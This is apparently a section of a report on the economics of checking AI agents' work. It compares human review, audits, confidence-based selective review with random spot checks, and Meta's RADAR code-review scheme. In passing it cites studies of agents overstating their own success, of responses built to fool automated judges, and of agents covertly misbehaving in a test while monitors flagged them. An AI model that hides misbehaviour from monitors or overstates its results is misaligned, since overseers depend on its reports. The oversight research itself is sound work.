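Human review of every run takes about 167 hours a day, or more than 20 people working eight-hour days. The example assumes that reviewers miss 30% of the errors however many runs they read. At $2,000 per error, human review no longer costs less than the audit once reviewers miss more than 44%, which is not far above the miss rate in Yan's experiment. A faster review could still be worthwhile at $200 per error, because reviewers who spent one minute on each run instead of ten could miss up to 58% of the errors and still cost less than the audit.

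The $0.50 for an audit is close to what researchers have paid for a model to review a coding agent's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that an ordinary review cost $0.23 per change, and $0.52 when they told the model to look for bugs. The $10 for human review may be too low for code, because the author also has to work on the change during review. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google that authors spend about 60 minutes actively working on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it. At the example's hourly rate, that would add $60 per change, though some of that time goes into improving the code.

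### How much a person still has to check

These totals assume the company checks every run or none. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a person would still need to check in the kind of document work financial firms do.

The study covers six workflows: extracting fixed fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling account balances, classifying clients under EU investment rules, summarising long filings, and comparing fees across several filings. Ahuja ran four models on each workflow in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations. In the plain set-up, the model only had to do the task. In another, it also had to cite the source of each item, give a confidence level, and decline to answer when the document held no answer. The most elaborate set-up added a step in which the model re-read its output against the source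 and corrected it. Ahuja repeated every run three times and scored 5,093 items.

Ahuja judged each of the 72 configurations against two standards. To pass the demonstration, a configuration had to get everything right once, on one case. To meet the production standard, it had to get at least 99% of items correct across all cases and repeats, give identical outputs for identical inputs, cite only real sources, and state confidence levels that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Fifty-seven configurations passed the demonstration, and 32 met the production standard.

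When asked whether an account balance reconciled, one of the models was right about as often as guessing would be, and it gave the correct amount of the discrepancy far less often. Someone who saw a demonstration in which it spotted one discrepancy could have mistakenly thought that it worked.

To find the share that needs review, Ahuja assumed that a person checks the items with the lowest confidence scores first. He used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold that would leave at most 1% of items wrong, then applied it to the other half.

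| Set-up | Average accuracy | Share a person must review | Error limit held | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With self-verification as well | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Stating sources and confidence therefore roughly halved the review work, even though it didn't make the answers more accurate. Self-verification reduced the work a little further, but it took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and stayed within the error limit least often. The set-up without self-verification also broke the limit in 3 of 20 configurations, although Ahuja describes self-verification as the only set-up that did. The difference between the two was one configuration, which could easily be chance.

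The 44% also looks too low. Ahuja calculated that self-verification would have needed 47% review even if the reviewer had known in advance where the errors were. A threshold chosen without that knowledge can't safely require less. The lower figure probably means that the threshold let people skip items they should have checked, or that the half of the cases it was tested on happened to be easier.

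Ahuja puts the review rate for the plain set-up at 100% because, he reasons, a reviewer without a confidence score has no basis for skipping anything. But with all four models, the plain set-up extracted fixed fields without a mistake. A firm that had checked about 300 of those fields at random and found no errors could have concluded that the error rate was probably below 1% and no longer reviewed every field. Accuracy across workflows ranged from 100% for extraction to 80% for reconciliation, so a firm can also use the type of task to decide where to focus its review.

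No human reviewers took part, and the calculation counts every item they would have checked as correct. That is why the plain set-up stayed within the limit 20 times out of 20. If reviewers missed 30% of the errors, as in the invented company, checking everything from the plain set-up would still leave about 1.1% of items wrong on average, which is over the limit.

Ahuja also reports a mistake in his answer key. One test case described a client whose figures fell below every threshold for professional status, but the key listed the client as meeting them. Two models lost marks for giving the correct answer, and another looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja had recomputed his statistics with a second program and traced every number in the paper to a check, and all the checks passed. He found the error only because one result seemed implausible. His checks compared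 the results with the answer key, so they could not reveal that the key was wrong. A company that audits its agent against a faulty policy file has the same problem.

Ahuja worked alone and chose the acceptance standards himself. Documents for four of the six workflows were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so real work may need more review. He calls the sample modest and the comparison of the three set-ups underpowered. The study is a reason to measure the review share in any pilot, but 49% and 44% are poor estimates of what another firm would find.

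### Sending only doubtful or costly cases to people

Selective review, in which people see only the cases that are uncertain or expensive to get wrong, applies the break-even rule to one item at a time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out the calculation for a single field, such as the total on an invoice. Let *q* be the probability that the agent got the field right, and *r* the probability that it is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. Accepting it costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is cheaper when

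*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

If a human review costs $10 and leaves 1% of fields wrong, a field where an error costs $200 should go to a person when the agent is less than 94% likely to be right. At $2,000 per error the threshold rises to 98.5%, and at $10 per error no field is worth reviewing. A company that uses one threshold for every field will therefore review too many fields where errors cost little or too few where they cost a lot.

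The rule needs a reliable value for *q*, and an agent's stated confidence rarely provides one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods it tested. Such scores can still help rank cases, but a company would have to compare them with real outcomes before treating "90%" as a probability.

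A confidence score can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing what to review. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer. Its confidence doesn't help identify the 20% that are wrong. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something close to this in a small model that answered mostly reading-comprehension questions. The model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 7 percentage points on average, but it took just 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers. Almost every answer had a confidence above one half. Accepting only those answers gave an accuracy of 82%, compared with 80% for all answers.

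Alves and Vermeersch did much better with a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether an answer is correct. At the same cut-off, the accepted answers were 95% correct and included 76% of all correct answers. By that measure, about 65% of the answers could have skipped review. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack, and it carried over only modestly to kinds of questions the classifier hadn't seen in training.

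Confidence is harder to judge for a whole run than for a single answer. Kaddour and colleagues asked each of three models to estimate whether a coding agent built on that model had solved each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | How well the prediction separated good runs from bad (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
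| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A company that reviewed the lowest-scoring 30% of runs would catch little more than 30% of the failures, about as many as if it picked runs at random. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. It also seemed to make Claude's and Gemini's scores better at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, though the sample was too small to be sure.

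The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may assess their own work more accurately. Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from flaws in the benchmark, since OpenAI later judged many SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken.

Training may make an agent's stated confidence more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence that matched how its tasks turned out. The agent became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, and it did not become worse at the tasks. However, it did not learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A company could use this kind of confidence rating to decide which jobs to give to people from the start, but not to decide which of ten similar refunds to check.

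A good signal can reduce the need for review, as shown by a comparison cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* between two systems with nearly equal accuracy. The comparison comes from *READY or Not*, in which Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence, and the evaluation then determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. To reach the same target, GPT-5.4 needed review in 9.6 percentage points more cases than Sonnet 5, probably because Sonnet's confidence better predicted its errors. At $10 per review and 1,000 cases a day, the extra reviews would cost $960 a day.

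The target in that comparison was 76%, which is far too low for many kinds of work, and a higher target would require more review. Chatrath and colleagues chose each review policy on one set of cases and confirmed it on others, which guards against choosing a threshold that happens to suit only the first set.

### Looking at a sample of the skipped cases

Selective review also needs random checks of the skipped cases, like those made by the insurance-claims team that Pan and colleagues interviewed. Otherwise, if the agent starts to misread a new invoice format but its confidence stays high, nobody reviews those invoices and the records show no increase in errors.

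*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses such spot checks to adjust the threshold automatically. A person reviews every case whose confidence is below the threshold and a small random share of the rest. Suppose the company wants at most 20% of errors to escape review and spot-checks 5% of the high-confidence cases. When ordinary review finds an error, the threshold moves down slightly, because review caught it. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold moves up 75 times as far. Spot checks cover one high-confidence case in twenty, so each error they find represents about twenty errors, most of which escaped review.

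Let *α* be the target share of escaped errors, *γ* the share of high-confidence cases that get a spot check, *η* a number that sets how far the threshold moves each time, and *n* the expected number of errors. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from *α* by at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*.

In 100 days, the invented company's agent makes about 4,000 errors. With *η* at 0.01 and spot checks on 5% of the high-confidence cases, the share of errors that escape would be within 3 percentage points of the target. If 0.1% of those cases are spot-checked, the formula guarantees only that the share is within 27.5 points, and without spot checks it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare, because *n* is then small.

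This method's guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uninformative, but it then saves little work. If errors are equally common at every level of confidence, a company must review about 80% of the cases to catch 80% of the errors. Informative scores let the company meet its target with fewer reviews, and the spot checks make sure that it does.

In tests on screening harmful responses, annotating interviews and labelling data, the share of errors that got through generally stayed close to the target, but slightly exceeded it on one set that included responses designed to fool automated judges. In the interview test, a stronger model acted as the reviewer in place of a human. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right and that every review costs the same. If the reviewer missed 30% of errors, about 44% would get through at a target of 20%, because the reviewer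 would also miss 30% of the other 80%.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) gives a small example of this arrangement. Experts checked a model's decisions about data from clinical-trial documents by reviewing the 40 with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random. They agreed with 35 of the 40 and all of the 24. However, finding no errors in 24 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, there would be a 9% chance that all five disagreements fell among the 40.

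The company should also count errors separately for the two groups. In that example, 5 of the 64 reviewed decisions (8%) were wrong, but that rate would be a misleading estimate for the whole data set because the experts deliberately reviewed the least confident decisions. *Transect* (2026), a tool for evaluating agents' long runs, records why it selected each judgement for a second look, so users can separate the groups.

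### Combining the options by stakes and reversibility

A company can use different options for different kinds of work. Suppose the invented company's 1,000 daily runs fall into three groups, each with a 4% error rate, and the checks have the same costs and accuracy as before.

| Type of run | Runs | Loss per error | Unchecked | Human review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal notes | 500 | $20, mostly recoverable | **$400** | $5,120 | $860 |
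| Changes to customer records | 400 | $200, mostly recoverable | $3,200 | $4,960 | **$2,272** |
| Payments abroad | 100 | $2,000, not recoverable | $8,000 | **$3,400** | $8,128 |
| All runs | 1,000 | | $11,600 | $13,480 | $11,260 |

The cheapest option for each group is in bold. Together they cost $6,072 a day, 46% less than the cheapest single option. They also take about 22 hours of people's time instead of 167, counting both the reviews and the flags. Reading 20 randomly chosen internal notes each day would add $200. After 15 days the company would have read 300 and could see whether the error rate was still near 4%.

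The saving depends on sorting the runs correctly. Each payment mistakenly sorted into the unchecked notes adds $46 to the expected daily cost, and the company may not notice the mistake because nobody looks at most of that group.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the largest deployment of such a scheme with published results. Meta uses it to decide which code changes can go live without human review. A change must first pass fixed rules, which exclude, for example, code that affects financial reporting. A model then predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a set risk level continue. Finally, a language model reads the code and must confidently classify every part of it as safe. A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer.

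The allowed risk level depends on where the change came from. For automated tools with a good safety record, the safest 50% of changes can qualify, and for less proven tools, the safest 20%. For changes submitted by employees, the default is the safest 5%. These changes can go live immediately and a person reviews them later, but RADAR waives that review if they pass stricter tests. An automated tool must have caused no incident in the previous 60 days, which resembles Jarmak's rule that an agent earns authority separately for each class of action.

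RADAR had examined about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them live. Engineers reverted the changes it examined a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth as high. Adams and colleagues don't claim that RADAR caused these differences, and much of the gap would exist without it, because it picks changes that look safe. In their example of the risk model's accuracy, the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, which would make those changes 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause one, whoever reviewed them.

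Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues infer from the low overall rates that this did no harm, but they don't report the rates before and after, so the overall rates could hide a rise. Their figures on time saved are also uncertain. They report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They also report that changes spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review.

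RADAR shows that a company can run a mixed scheme on a very large scale without an obvious increase in failures. Only a randomised trial could show what the skipped reviews would have caught.

Some experimental evidence supports concentrating people's attention. Jarmak cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which having people review only the cases a monitor had flagged improved detection by about 15%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with having them oversee everything. The agents in that study were covertly misbehaving in a test environment, so the gain may differ for ordinary mistakes in a company's work.

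There is less evidence for sorting by reversibility. Jarmak says reversibility should help decide which cases reach a person, along with the likely consequences, how unfamiliar the case is and whether the monitors disagree. She uses a similar division in her own fleet of agents but hasn't measured whether it saves attention or lets more errors through. The main argument for reviewing irreversible actions beforehand is that a later audit can't recover the loss. This holds only if the company can recognise those actions, and the Medicare case shows that doing so can be hard.

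Many companies also arrange their checks from cheapest to most expensive, with fixed rules first, then a model, then a person. GitLab, which sells developer software, recommends such layers and a lighter review for documentation than for access-control code, but offers no measurements. Jarmak traces the order she recommends to a single practitioner's account and says nobody has tested it independently, though letting a cheap rule catch what it can makes economic sense.

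When people sample the cases that no monitor flagged, Jarmak recommends deliberately including types of work where the monitors are likely to fail, because a sample of mostly easy cases would reveal little. To estimate the overall miss rate, they then have to weight the results by how common each type of work is. If payments abroad make up 10% of the runs but half of the sample, each error found among them should get a weight of one fifth.
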